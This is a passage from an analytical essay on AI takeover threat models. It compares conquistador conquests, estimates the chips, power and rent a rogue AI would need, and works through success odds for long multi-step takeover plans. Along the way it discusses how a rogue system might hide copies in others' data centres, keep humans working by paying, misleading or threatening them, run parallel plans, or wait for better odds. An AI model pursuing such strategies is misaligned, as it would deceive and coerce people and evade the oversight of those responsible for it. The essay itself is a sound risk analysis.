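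Albuquerque's success is the best evidence that a small force could succeed without an epidemic, since he had no help from plague or civil war. But he had excellent ships and wanted only ports, so his case shows less about how a small force could control a whole society. Kokotajlo may well be right that disease was not essential in Mexico or Peru either, but two conquests that both took place during epidemics can't establish that.

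Local allies are a stronger reason not to describe these as victories by tiny forces. At the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so the Spanish made up roughly 1% of his army. Many of these warriors had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. The Spanish later betrayed their allies and took control of the region.

Kokotajlo thinks this makes the comparison with AI stronger. He imagines a war between two groups of people, one with AI advisers, rather than a war between people and robots. The group with advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are in charge. This is more believable than a war in which an AI system has to build its own army. But the system would depend on people who could change their minds, as some of Cortés's allies did. Unlike the Aztecs' enemies, these people could take warning from the history of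 the conquistadors.

Cortés had another advantage over an AI system, because his soldiers could eat the local food. An AI system needs chips and electricity, which people currently supply.

### Chips, electricity and workers

The next table shows what Karnofsky's copies would need, assuming the same rent, ten copies per chip, and one kilowatt for each chip and its cooling.

| Copies | Chips | Power | Rent for a year |
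|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 megawatt | $26 million |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 100 megawatts | $2.6 billion |
| 300 million | 30 million | 30,000 megawatts | $790 billion |

Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's ranking that month. Running 300 million copies of the AI system would take about 32 sites of that size and roughly as much electricity as Britain uses. Renting that capacity would cost more than the $725 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest in 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results.

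Nobody could hide an operation that large. Cold Takes suggests that a huge population of AI systems could occupy a small space, possibly underground, but on these figures even a million copies would use a tenth as much power as Colossus 2. A rogue system would have a better chance of hiding the copies among legitimate work in somebody else's data centres. Ten thousand copies would be much easier to hide than a million, and could still do the work of a large company.

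The supply of AI chips is growing fast. Nvidia, the main maker, more than doubled its revenue in the year to July 2026, according to Fortune. More efficient software would also let each chip run more copies, though developers can't assume that efficiency will keep improving without limit. Barak and Edelman point out that if AI systems improve mainly by using more computing power, a system would have to acquire chips to become more intelligent and couldn't just rewrite its own code. Each large purchase would give people another chance to notice the system.

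The system would need workers too. Luna could choose its stock and interview job applicants, but Andon Labs handled the permits, formally employed the staff and told one of them to leave. Keeping a data centre running takes electricians, power-station operators and people to replace broken parts, who all depend on many other trades. Karnofsky expects people to put AI systems in charge of many robots, vehicles and weapons because it will be profitable. If they do, a rogue system will need fewer human workers. Until then, a rogue system that killed or drove away most people would soon lose its electricity, so such a system would have a strong reason to keep people working by paying, misleading or threatening them.

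### The arithmetic of long plans

Taking control of all this would take many steps, such as getting money, finding allies, securing computers and preventing anyone from switching them off. If a plan has twenty necessary steps and each has a 90% chance of success, the whole plan has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of success.

If the planner can retry each failed step once, and the second attempt is independent of the first, a step fails only when both attempts do. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so a 20-step plan has a 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, chance of success. Without retries, the chance is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

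In practice, a second attempt is rarely independent of the first. If a step failed because the planner had misunderstood how a bank checks its customers, the next attempt will probably fail for the same reason. A failed attempt can also prevent a second one by exposing the plan or by doing something irreversible, such as destroying the only working prototype.

The table shows how much difference this makes. Each first attempt has a 90% chance of success in every row but the last, and the middle rows allow one retry.

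| Assumption | Chance that a step succeeds | Chance that all twenty succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 90% | 12% |
| Retries are independent | 99% | 82% |
| One failure in five exposes the plan | 97.2% | 57% |
| Half of failures have a cause that also defeats the retry | 94.5% | 32% |
| Both problems together | 93.6% | 27% |
| No retries, but the planner waits for better opportunities | 97% | 54% |

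The same arithmetic makes long plans hard to learn. Barak and Edelman observe that if each step may lead to a dead end, the chance that an attempt teaches the system anything useful can fall exponentially with the number of steps. A system that failed at a coup also couldn't return the country to its earlier state and try something else, as AlphaZero could with any chess position.

An AI system could improve its odds by preparing several plans. If three independent plans each have a 27% chance of success, there is a 61% chance that at least one works. But if people discovered one plan, they might look for the others.

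Waiting for a better chance also helps. As the last row shows, a planner that acts only when its chance of success is 97% does better, even without retries, than one that accepts 90% and faces exposure and shared causes of failure. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid hopeless attacks on the government until they see a chance to win together. He expects some warning signs but doubts that people would respond in time. But waiting is also risky, because developers might replace the system with a newer one, investigators might find it, or people might improve their defences.

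Different systems might also make separate attempts. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Lee's world of many competing systems could therefore be more dangerous in this respect than a world with one, unless people learned enough from early failures to stop later attempts from succeeding.

Destruction usually takes fewer steps than construction. A five-step plan in which each step has a 90% chance of success works 59% of the time, even without retries. Someone attacking a power grid also needs to find only one weak point that the defenders have missed. An AI system that relied on the grid would lose its own power, though, so this advantage would be greatest for one that had a separate supply or didn't need to survive. For other AI systems, threatening an attack might be enough. Karnofsky suggests that people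 would hesitate to attack a base from which AI systems could do great damage, just as governments hesitate to attack many small countries today.
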